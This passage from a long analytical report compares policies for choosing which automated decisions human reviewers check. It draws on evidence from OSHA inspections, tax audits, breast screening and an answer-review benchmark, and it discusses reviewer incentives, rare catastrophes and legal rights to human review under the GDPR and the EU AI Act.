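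The insurer would have to audit 900 of these claims to estimate the error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. The audit would take 90 hours, or two hours a day for 45 days, and about $11,500 of harm that the team could have averted in that time would go unaverted. If the audit found an error rate of 6%, reviewing these claims first would avert $386 of harm an hour. That policy would avert $3,920 more a day than the old one and recover the cost of the audit in three days.

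If the audit confirms the 2% rate, the insurer has given up the $11,500 without changing its policy. If it finds a 6% rate instead, switching to the better policy would avert about $980,000 more harm over 250 working days. The audit is therefore worthwhile if the chance of finding a 6% rate was more than about 1.2% beforehand.

The same reasoning limits how much auditing the insurer should do. Once it knows the rate is well below 3.6%, another 900 audits are unlikely to change its choice of policy, and the team can spend most of those hours on ordinary review. It should increase the audits again when the software changes or a new kind of claim appears, because the earlier audits didn't measure how often the system makes mistakes under the new conditions.

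## Which routing policy averts most harm with the same reviewer time?

The best field evidence favours ranking cases by expected harm, which is a form of hybrid routing. It comes from workplace safety, where inspectors have much the same problem as the insurer's reviewers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). An inspection can prevent injuries, just as a review can prevent harm from a wrong decision, so it matters which workplaces they choose.

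### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA inspection programme. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces whose injury rates had been highest two years earlier. Many of its local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their lists, so software randomly chose which ones to inspect. The researchers compared the workplaces it chose with those it passed over, using 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010.

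Within about four years, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces that the lottery picked and 28% of the others. After adjusting for this imperfect match with the lottery, Johnson and colleagues estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those causing days away from work) over five years, a fall of 9%.

Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, gives a much lower estimate of 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. It uses the analysis the researchers specified in advance, which covers four years instead of five and does not adjust for inspections in the comparison group. The estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the foundation called it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". Li and Singleton's *The Effect of Workplace Inspections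 on Worker Safety* (2019) compares workplaces on either side of the programme's cut-off. It finds fewer injuries in the year after inspection but no effect in later years, which also suggests that 2.4 may be too high.

Inspections look worthwhile whether each one prevents 2.4 injuries or 0.8. Johnson and colleagues, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), put the social benefit of an inspection at about $125,000, or 35 times its cost to OSHA. With the lower injury estimate, the benefit would still be about 12 times the cost.

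The researchers then asked how many injuries OSHA could have averted by sending the same number of inspections elsewhere.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (OSHA's rule) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by a statistical model | 2.1 |
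| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

OSHA never used the last three rules, so these figures are estimates. The researchers trained their models on a random half of the workplaces in the lottery. They then used the models to identify which workplaces in the other half each rule would choose, and measured how much the lottery's inspections had reduced injuries at those workplaces. They repeated this with 250 random splits.

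The simplest alternative achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. Conversable Economist suggests this is because injury rates fluctuate from year to year. A workplace with one terrible year may already have fixed the problem by the time an inspector arrives, but one with four bad years probably hasn't.

### Why risk did almost as well as effect

Inspectors can target the workplaces with the most predicted injuries (targeting by risk) or those where an inspection should prevent the most injuries (targeting by effect). Targeting by effect matches the goal of averting the most harm per reviewer hour. In theory, targeting by a perfect estimate of the effect can't do worse than targeting by an estimate of risk, but in this study the choice between risk and effect made hardly any difference.

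One explanation is that an inspection may reduce injuries by a similar percentage everywhere. If it prevents 9% of injuries, it will prevent 5.4 at a workplace that would otherwise have 60, and 0.9 at one that would otherwise have 10. Inspecting the riskiest workplaces then prevents the most injuries. Likewise, if reviewers have the same catch rate on every claim, take equally long over each and never overturn a correct decision, ranking claims by expected harm, *p* × *h*, gives the same order as ranking them by *v*.

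Risk is also easier to estimate than the effect of an inspection. Researchers can eventually count the injuries at a workplace that OSHA didn't inspect and compare them with the prediction. Johnson and colleagues found that their predictions explained about 70% of the variation. They couldn't check an estimated effect this way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. Choosing workplaces by an imprecise estimate of the effect can easily avert no more injuries than choosing them by a good estimate of risk.

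The results don't show which of the two rules is better. The risk rule did slightly better in both versions of a check on the target lists for 2007 to 2010. Assignment to inspection prevented 0.79 and 0.97 injuries a year at the workplaces the risk rule would have chosen, compared with 0.59 and 0.66 at those the effect rule would have chosen. The standard errors were about 0.3, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

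The size of the gain over OSHA's own rule is uncertain too. In a 2019 working paper, Johnson and colleagues estimated that better targeting would have averted over twice as many injuries and created more than $1 billion in social value. In the published version, their estimates are up to twice as many injuries and up to $850 million.

The researchers found no sign that targeting also reduces injuries at workplaces that inspectors don't visit, as it might if managers became more careful when they expected a visit. Workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but the ones that inspectors skipped had no fewer injuries. Managers may not have known where the cut-off was, since it changed from year to year and OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list.

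The study's main weakness for comparing escalation policies is that it holds constant the number of inspections rather than the inspectors' hours. OSHA's programme used injury rates, while the alternative rules use the number of injuries, which favours large workplaces. At ten injuries per 100 workers, a factory with 1,000 workers has 100 injuries a year and a workshop with 50 workers has five. If the factory takes three times as long to inspect, a rule that doubles the injuries averted per inspection could avert fewer per hour.

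### When the riskiest cases respond least

The people at highest risk may also not be the ones an intervention helps most. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses an experiment in which more than 53,000 college students could receive messages encouraging them to renew their financial aid applications. Contacting students with a middling chance of renewing was most effective, and contacting those least likely to renew on their own was counterproductive.

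A reminder makes the most difference to students who might or might not renew, because those who are almost certain to renew don't need it and those who have decided to leave college won't act on it. In one year of the experiment, contacting everyone raised the share who applied early by 6.4 percentage points, from an average of 37%. Athey and colleagues estimated that contacting half of the students under their preferred rule would achieve about 75% of that benefit, compared with 50% for contacting a random half.

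Their preferred approach combined predictions of what students would do without a message and evidence about who responded to one. The predictions were accurate, and the evidence addressed the right question.

It isn't clear which pattern is more common. *Predictive vs Causal Targeting of Social Interventions*, the abstract of a research talk, says there is little evidence from policy settings that the people at highest risk benefit most. It adds that learning to target by effect is hard without large randomised trials, which are rare.

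The difference between risk and effect doesn't change how the second insurer ranks its claims, because expected harm and value per minute both put large and uncertain claims first. The example assumes that reviewers catch 50% of the errors in those claims, and the two orders would differ only if they caught fewer than about 24%. The insurer therefore needs only enough evidence to be sure that reviewers catch more than that on its riskiest claims, rather than a precise catch rate for every claim.

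### Errors that reviewers can fix

Park and colleagues compared two ways of ranking answers for review, using 720 answers of the kind a language model might give to questions about company finances and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong. One queue ranked answers by *r*, the estimated risk of an error. The other used their review-value score, *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*, where *c* is ease of correction, *h* is severity and *q* is review cost, which was the same for every answer.

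When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, the two queues found errors almost equally well, but what happened next differed greatly.

| Share remaining after 144 reviews | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that nobody reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers still uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Severity-weighted errors that nobody reviewed | 54.9% | 66.8% |

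There were 360 wrong answers, so even a perfect queue would leave 216 (60%) unreviewed. Both queues used almost every review on a wrong answer, but the risk queue selected only about 43 errors that were correctable under the benchmark's definition, compared with about 102 for the review-value queue.

The last row shows that the review-value queue left more severe errors unreviewed, which seems to contradict this result. The weights the researchers gave each type of error explain why.

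| Type of error | Ease of correction (*c*) | Severity (*h*) | *c* × *h* | Errors reviewed in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 56 of 60 |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise reported as a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 30 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 13 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 45 of 120 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 of 60 |

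Wrong numbers are the least severe kind of error but the easiest to correct, so reviewers check nearly all of them. They check none of the answers that overstate their scope. The risk queue leaves less total severity unreviewed because it picks more of the severe errors, but most of those count as impossible to correct in the benchmark.

The second row of the results ignores severity, and the third counts reviewed errors in full even if they stay in place, so neither measures harm averted directly. Together, they show that the review-value queue averts more harm within the benchmark. No correctable error has a severity above 2, so the risk queue's 43 corrections remove at most 86 points of severity, while the review-value queue's 102 corrections remove at least 102.

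That result depends on what reviewers can do. The benchmark assumes that reviewers can't fix a wrong conclusion, although a real reviewer could rewrite the answer or withhold it. Reviewers using the risk queue see errors worth about 325 points, compared with about 239 for the review-value queue. If they could deal with 60% of the errors the benchmark treats as unfixable, the risk queue would avert more harm.

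Park and colleagues chose the weights themselves and created the errors artificially, so their figures show how the score behaves under those assumptions, not how much it would help a real team. When they randomly changed the values underlying the ease-of-correction weights by up to 0.1, the review-value queue always left fewer errors uncorrected than the risk queue. With changes of up to 0.3, it did so 84% of the time. Raising all the values by 0.2 made it slightly worse than the risk queue. A team using such a score should measure how often its own reviewers correct each type of error, for example by seeding known mistakes.

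### How the best ranking changes with the number of reviews

The best way to rank cases can depend on how many the team can review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, using software that predicts whether the Columbia River in the north-western United States will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. The software was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. The main scenario assigns a penalty of 100 units to missing a warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review.

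The study tested several ways of choosing which days an expert should review, including its own system, EcoTrust. EcoTrust estimates the chance of an error from six kinds of warning sign, such as disagreement between models and unusual weather or river conditions. The study fixed the share of days the expert had to review and compared how the methods ranked the days at each share.

| Share of days reviewed | Best ranking |
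|---|---|
| 5–10% | A model trained on the weather and river data to predict the software's errors |
| 15–20% | Chow's rule, based on the software's own confidence |
| 30–50% | Selective classification, which also uses confidence |

A ranking that is good at finding the few most valuable reviews may not be good at finding the next hundred. The result also comes from one river and a few errors, so another set of years could produce a different order. It doesn't show that every team with time to review 10% of its cases should train a separate model.

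EcoTrust was slightly better than the software's confidence at telling errors from correct predictions, but it led to worse decisions. When each method chose how many days to review, Chow's rule reviewed 31% of days and EcoTrust 44%. Not counting the reviews themselves, the remaining errors caused about 0.11 units of harm a day under Chow's rule and 0.13 under EcoTrust. Chow's rule averted about 8.1 units of harm per review, compared with 5.7 for EcoTrust.

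This is because the costs are very unequal. If the software predicts a cool day, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1%, because a miss costs 100 times as much as a review. If it predicts a warm day, the chance has to be above 33%. EcoTrust therefore had to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, with only 1,195 days of data to learn from. Its overall skill at ranking errors was a poor guide to its accuracy in that narrow range.

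A composite score with hand-chosen weights did worse than the other rankings at every review rate shown. Yu and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because they ranked days by expected saving, the estimated chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. A hand-weighted score isn't a probability, so the result can be far off. Suppose the score is 0.10 for a predicted cool day whose true chance of error is 0.5%. The expected loss would appear to be 10 units instead of 0.5, and the day would rank above a predicted warm day with a 60% chance of error and an expected loss of 1.8. Hand-chosen weights can also let a weak warning sign outweigh a strong one.

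Calibration matters for the other methods too. With deliberately overconfident software, Chow's rule had a loss of 1.48 units a day and EcoTrust 0.57. EcoTrust had the lower loss on six of 13 ordinary versions of the software. Most of its advantage seems to come from correcting the confidence score, because a much simpler correction did about as well as the six warning signs.

No ranking worked reliably in unfamiliar conditions. At ten other river stations, the software was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. EcoTrust's check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, so it sent everything to the expert. Sending everything to the expert gave the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations, assuming the expert never made a mistake and had unlimited time. When Yu and colleagues limited the number of reviews, EcoTrust and Chow's rule performed almost identically. All the reviewers in the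 study were simulated, and they made mistakes at the same rate on easy and hard days.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, tested risk-based allocation with real radiologists and about 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. For the other half, software scored the mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

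| | Software-supported reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women with cancer found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The software-supported arrangement needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The share of women who were called back but did not have cancer was about the same, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

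Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. The results published in 2026 therefore cover interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher, and it did. It did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers, and it did not measure deaths.

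MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can move its second readers away from low-risk women without missing more cancers that soon cause symptoms. It is weaker evidence about routing itself, because the radiologists could also see the software's scores and the areas it had marked as suspicious, which may have helped them find cancers regardless of who got a second reader. To separate the two effects, a trial would have to give every radiologist the software's help and compare second readings allocated by risk with the same number allocated at random.

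### What favours each kind of routing

Uncertainty-based routing is a good choice when mistakes do similar amounts of harm and reviews take similar amounts of time. It also needs confidence scores that are still reliable on current cases, and reviewers who do better than the system on the uncertain cases. Yu and colleagues calculated that their expert would have to be right at least 93% of the time to improve accuracy on the days that EcoTrust escalated, because the software was already right on 93% of them.

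When stakes vary widely, expected harm is a better starting point. It needs no randomised trial, and the workplace study suggests it can capture most of the possible benefit. An organisation can then divide expected harm by review time and adjust for the catch rate in a few broad groups of cases. Estimating a separate effect for every case makes sense only when the organisation has a lot of randomised data and good reason to think reviewers do badly on the riskiest cases.

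Stakes-based routing has an advantage when the organisation knows the stakes but can't trust its error probabilities, as with new software or a new kind of case. Suppose the second insurer's confidence scores became meaningless, so that the system was wrong on 4.3% of all large claims whether or not it seemed confident. The hybrid policy would keep sending reviewers the claims labelled "uncertain". If reviewers still took 30 minutes over each, with the same catch and false overturn rates, they would cause about $34 more harm per hour than they averted, because errors would be rare in these claims and reviewers often overturn right decisions on them. A team that took all large claims in order of arrival would avert about $148 an hour.

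The hybrid policy would again avert $190 of harm per reviewer hour if the scores became reliable again. An insurer with new software could therefore start with stakes-based routing, use random audits to check the scores, and switch to the hybrid policy once the audits show that "uncertain" claims contain more errors.

### How to compare two policies fairly

None of the studies above compared policies over the same number of reviewer hours. They counted inspections, messages, answers, days or readings instead. An organisation can use its own cases to compare policies over equal reviewer hours.

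The insurer could randomly split each day's 10,000 claims in half, apply the hybrid policy to one half and the stakes-based policy to the other, and give each half 10 of the 20 reviewer hours. It would then be testing both policies on the same kinds of claims on the same days, so a run of unusual hospital bills wouldn't favour either one. The same reviewers should spend equal time on both halves, at similar times of day, because differences in skill or fatigue could otherwise look like differences between policies.

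The insurer should decide how to measure harm before it sees any results, and use the same weights for both policies. If it scored each policy using that policy's own estimates of the stakes, a policy with inflated estimates would appear to avert more harm. People who don't know which policy selected a claim should judge whether each override was right and how much harm it prevented or caused. The insurer can then repeat the calculation with other plausible weights to see whether the same policy still averts more harm.

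Both halves also need a random audit of unreviewed claims, with the same chances of selection and the same hours. Both policies might miss the same serious errors, in which case a third policy would be better than either.

Even a fair comparison takes time when a few large errors account for most of the harm. The true difference between these two policies is about $82 an hour, and the insurer would need about 66 working days to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With the same day-to-day variation, a difference of $10 an hour would take more than 4,000 working days to detect. If two policies are that close, the insurer may as well choose the one that is simpler to run.

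## Can maximising harm averted per hour put review in the wrong place?

Ranking cases by value per hour can concentrate review on the people whose cases are quickest to check. Black and colleagues found this when they simulated ways of choosing which US taxpayers to audit. A tax examiner spends time looking for underpaid tax, much as a claims reviewer looks for wrong payments. An audit also takes up the taxpayer's time and causes worry, even if the return was correct.

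### Three ways to choose tax audits

The researchers trained their models on the random audits described earlier. In the first two simulations, the IRS could audit 0.644% of returns (about 1.1 million a year), its average for 2010–2014. In the third, it could spend $125 million, roughly what it spent on examiners' time in an average year. The table shows the results for one type of model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

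| What the ranking used | Limit | Whom it mostly chose | Revenue a year | Audits that found no significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return is wrong | 1.1 million audits | Lower-middle and middle incomes | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Expected underpayment | 1.1 million audits | High incomes | $10.2 billion | 23% |
| Expected underpayment per dollar of audit cost | $125 million | Low incomes | $21.1 billion | 35% |

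In the first simulation, a return counted as wrong if it understated tax by at least $200. A simpler model, similar to those the IRS has used, was worse than the random forest at finding wrong returns but raised twice as much money. The random forest chose nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Black and colleagues suggest that errors may be easier to predict on lower-income returns, so a model that looks for near-certain errors will favour those returns even if the errors are small.

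Predicting the amount of the underpayment moved audits towards high incomes and more than tripled revenue. Switching from uncertainty-based routing to ranking by expected harm is the same change. But about 260,000 people a year would have had an audit that found no significant error, compared with about 39,000 under the first ranking.

Dividing expected underpayments by audit cost moved audits almost entirely to low incomes, because an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. The IRS does many audits of poorer people by post and more audits of richer people in person. The case for dividing by cost was strong on revenue alone, since in the model, spending the same $125 million on the largest expected underpayments, whatever each audit cost, raised only $2.2 billion.

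The $21.1 billion is probably much too high. It comes to $169 for each dollar of examiners' time, while Boning and colleagues found that real in-person audits brought in about $11 for each dollar of examiners' direct wages. Black and colleagues took the underpayments from line-by-line audits but the costs from ordinary ones, many of which check only a few items. They therefore assumed that a cheap postal audit finds everything a line-by-line one would. They also lacked the IRS's models and couldn't count the time spent on appeals.

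### What the revenue figures left out

Dividing revenue by cost is the right way to choose audits that raise the most money from a fixed budget, but money raised is not the same as harm averted. A postal audit is especially cheap when the taxpayer doesn't reply, because the IRS then generally disallows the claim. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers, ended with a finding against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or inadequate.

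Some of those people were probably entitled to the credit. Refusing it to them is a false overturn, which the formula for the value of a review already counts. But the formula should also subtract the burden on people who receive the right decision. If *u* is the average burden of a review on the person concerned, the value of a review becomes:

*v* = *p* × *c* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *b* × *h*′ − *u*

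Suppose a postal audit takes half an hour and recovers $200 on average, while an in-person audit takes 30 hours and recovers $9,000. The postal audit recovers more per hour, at $400 compared with $300. But suppose the postal audit also costs taxpayers an average of $80 in lost time, delayed refunds and wrongly refused credits, and the in-person audit costs them $1,000. After subtracting these costs, the in-person audit averts more harm per hour, at about $267 compared with $240.

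Even a complete count of harms doesn't determine who should bear them. When an organisation chooses harm weights, it can count losses to poorer people more heavily. It can also limit how unevenly it distributes reviews across groups and maximise harm averted within that limit.

Black and colleagues tested such a limit on the first ranking by requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises. This reduced revenue by about $50 million, or less than 2%. Requiring equal audit rates among people with wrong returns in every income group cut revenue by more than three-quarters, and the resulting audits still didn't meet the requirement. The researchers didn't test either limit on the cost-based ranking. The first limit would probably be much more expensive there, because it would replace many cheap audits with costly ones.

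### How deterrence changes the answer

Boning and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they looked only at in-person audits. Auditing someone in the bottom half of incomes takes about 28 hours and brings in about $5,000, or $178 an hour. Auditing someone in the top 0.1% takes about 65 hours and brings in about $95,000, or nearly $1,500 an hour. Black and colleagues' result therefore depends partly on the IRS's choice to audit poorer people by post, which a ranking by value per hour takes as given.

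Audits also make people pay more tax later. Boning and colleagues compared randomly audited taxpayers with similar people outside the random programme. The audited group paid about $300 more a year, and the difference lasted for the 14 years of the data. In today's money, the extra payments came to 3.2 times what the audits recovered.

The deterrent effect was similar across most of the income distribution, so including it multiplies the return on most in-person audits by about 4.2 and leaves their ranking much the same. But it can change whether an audit is worth doing. The average audit of someone with a below-median income initially recovers 96 cents for each dollar it costs. With deterrence, and allowing for the lower cost of adding audits to an existing programme, the return is about $5. For people between the 90th and 99th percentiles, it is about $12.50.

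Boning and colleagues then added the burden on taxpayers, which a survey put at $3,198 for an average in-person audit. If *R* is the revenue from an audit, *B* the burden and *C* the cost to the IRS, the cost to taxpayers of each dollar the government gains is:

(*R* + *B*) / (*R* − *C*)

Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, each dollar spent on audits raises $4.78 and imposes a burden of $0.50 on taxpayers. Taxpayers therefore lose about $5.28 for a net government gain of $3.78, or $1.40 per dollar gained. Between the 90th and 99th percentiles, they lose $1.13 per dollar gained. Auditing richer people is therefore better unless society values a dollar held by them much more than a dollar held by poorer people.

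These results don't settle how the IRS should divide its budget between postal and in-person audits. The deterrence estimates come from thorough audits, and a short letter may change behaviour less. The calculation assumes that the burden on taxpayers is proportional to the IRS's costs, so a postal audit would count as a very small burden even if it freezes a refund that a family needs for rent. Boning and colleagues also didn't measure whether audits deter people who only hear about them, and their deterrence estimates for the top 1% are imprecise.

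### Audits and race

A narrow definition of harm can distort review even before anyone divides harm averted by reviewer hours. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods.

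Much of the gap arises among people who claim the EITC. The researchers simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of these claimants, the share the IRS audited for 2014.

| What the ranking used | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted underpayment from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

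The IRS's actual rates were 3.00% and 1.04%, very close to the first row. Its main programme for these claimants looked for overclaimed credits. These often result from mistakes about which children a person can claim, which were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

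Looking for all underpaid tax would cost more per audit. Examiners' time costs about $370 for a claimant with substantial business income and $23 for other claimants. Changing the target would raise the share of audits in the more expensive group from 3% to 93%, so the IRS could afford fewer audits in the short term. But Elzayn and colleagues found much the same pattern when they accounted for these costs when choosing audits.

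Dividing by cost therefore doesn't always move review towards disadvantaged people. This is compatible with Black and colleagues' findings because they compared taxpayers at all income levels, while these simulations covered only people who claim the credit. In both studies, a broader definition of the harm moved audits away from people who were already receiving a large share of them.

### When teams are scored on the ratio

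A team may neglect slow, serious cases if managers score it on harm averted per hour. Some of this neglect is reasonable, because reviewing one slow case can prevent less harm than reviewing several quick ones. The danger is that the score doesn't reflect differences between cases that reviewers can see.

Suppose 10 of the second insurer's 100 large and uncertain claims are complex. Each takes two hours and averts $300 of harm, or $150 an hour. The other 90 take 20 minutes each and avert about $72, or $217 an hour. The averages for the whole group are still 30 minutes and $95 per claim, so a team with 50 hours can review all 100 claims and avert $9,500.

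If the insurer credits reviewers with the average $95 for every claim in the group, they get credit for only $47.50 an hour on complex claims. They can get $62 an hour on large claims that the system is confident about, so they have a reason to switch to those. The table shows what happens if they do.

| How the team spends 50 hours | Credited per hour | Actually averted per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 large and uncertain claims | $190 | $190 |
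| The 90 simpler ones, then large and confident claims | $196 | $155 |

The score rises while the harm averted falls by $1,760 a day. The insurer could prevent this by assigning claims instead of letting reviewers choose them, and by estimating the value of complex claims separately. It should also judge the team on the total harm it averts, because a team can raise its average by reviewing only the few best cases.

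Some organisations avoid a single target. The IRS, for example, keeps a balanced mix of cases. Reserving a minimum number of hours for complex cases serves a similar purpose. It may also be necessary, because a clerk who handles postal audits can't always take over a complicated business return.

### Staying below the threshold

People who know which cases get reviewed can change their behaviour to avoid review. If an insurer checked only claims above $500, a dishonest clinic could split a $900 bill into two bills of $450. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential partly for this reason, and its policy limited what Elzayn and colleagues could publish about them.

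Secrecy doesn't help if the score relies on information that the person supplies. Given perfect knowledge of who had underpaid, Black and colleagues' ranking would audit about 2% of the top tenth by reported income. When they grouped people by the income that auditors found, the rate in the top tenth was about 4.5%. Some people who owe a lot of tax therefore look much poorer on their returns than they are. They may be hiding income to pay less tax rather than to avoid an audit, but a policy that relied on reported income would still overlook them.

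Ranking cases by harm averted per hour also lets people escape review by making their cases take longer. Elzayn and colleagues warn that avoiding the taxpayers most likely to contest an audit could be unfair or create perverse incentives. Similarly, if an insurer reviewed fewer claims from clinics with aggressive lawyers, every clinic would have a reason to hire an aggressive lawyer.

Random audits make it harder to find a safe place below the threshold. Suppose a clinic gains *g* from a false claim, which auditors check with probability *π*. If they catch it, the clinic loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. Its expected profit is:

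(1 − *π*) × *g* − *π* × *F*

If there is no chance of an audit, cheating is profitable whatever the penalty. With a 2% chance, the penalty would have to exceed 49 times the gain to make a single false claim unprofitable. Repeated cheating is easier to stop. At the same audit rate, a clinic that submits 200 false claims a year has a 98% chance that auditors will check at least one. If auditors recognise only half of the false claims they check, the clinic has an 87% chance of being caught. The insurer can then examine the clinic's other claims.

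### Rare catastrophes

An estimate of average harm can include rare catastrophes, but one based on past cases often leaves them out. Suppose the second insurer's system also approves 20 unusual drug combinations a day, and one approval in 10,000 would kill a patient. If the insurer values a death at $10 million, the expected harm is $1,000 per approval. A reviewer who takes half an hour per approval and catches half of the dangerous ones would avert $1,000 of harm an hour, more than five times as much as the hybrid policy.

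The formula would put these approvals first if the insurer knew the risk. But there is a 61% chance that nobody would die in a year with 5,000 approvals, and the insurer would then estimate the harm as zero from its own records. The insurer needs other evidence, such as near misses, pharmacists' judgement or deaths at other insurers.

Common statistical methods can also hide extreme cases. Black and colleagues replaced the top and bottom 1% of underpayments with less extreme values to keep a few huge errors from dominating the model. This is often sensible for tax, but an insurer that did the same with its drug approvals would replace the deaths in its data with less serious harms.

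Even with accurate estimates, an organisation may not want to judge policies by the average alone. Suppose one policy leaves $36,000 of harm every day, and another leaves $30,000 on 99% of days and $600,000 on the other 1%, for an average of $35,700. The second is slightly better on average, but its worst days are almost 17 times as bad as a day under the first. An organisation could report the average harm on the worst 1% of days separately and set a limit on it. If even a well-reviewed system would exceed that limit, the organisation shouldn't automate those decisions.

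### Reviews that people are owed

Some people have a right to human review even if it is unlikely to change the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

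If the second insurer operated in the EU, its refusal to pay for an operation would probably count as a significant effect, whether or not the refusal was correct. A patient who asked for human intervention would need a reviewer with the authority to change the decision, since a reviewer who always approved the system's answer would be no real safeguard.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to review every decision. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

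Article 14 doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed most of the rules for these systems in July 2026, shortly before they were due to take effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act lists pricing and risk assessment for health insurance as high-risk but doesn't specifically mention claims handling, so the high-risk rules may not cover the insurer's system.

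The insurer should set aside time for the reviews it owes before it ranks any other cases. Suppose ten patients a day ask for a review, each review takes half an hour and averts $40 of harm on average, and the team spends its remaining 15 hours on cases chosen by the hybrid policy. The team would avert $3,250 of harm a day instead of $3,800. The $550 difference comes from respecting the patients' rights, and a manager isn't entitled to make it up by refusing the requests with the lowest expected value.

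Ranking these requests by *v* also has a practical problem, because the estimate of *p* usually comes from the same system whose decision the patient disputes. In the earlier misclassified implants example, the system would give a patient's complaint a low value for the same reason that it refused the claim. A patient who can explain the mistake to a person doesn't depend on the system's estimate.

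The insurer can still rank the rest of its cases by value per hour. It can also use that measure to order the owed reviews, as long as all of them will be finished on time. If the requests need more hours than the team has, the insurer has to hire more reviewers or automate fewer decisions.
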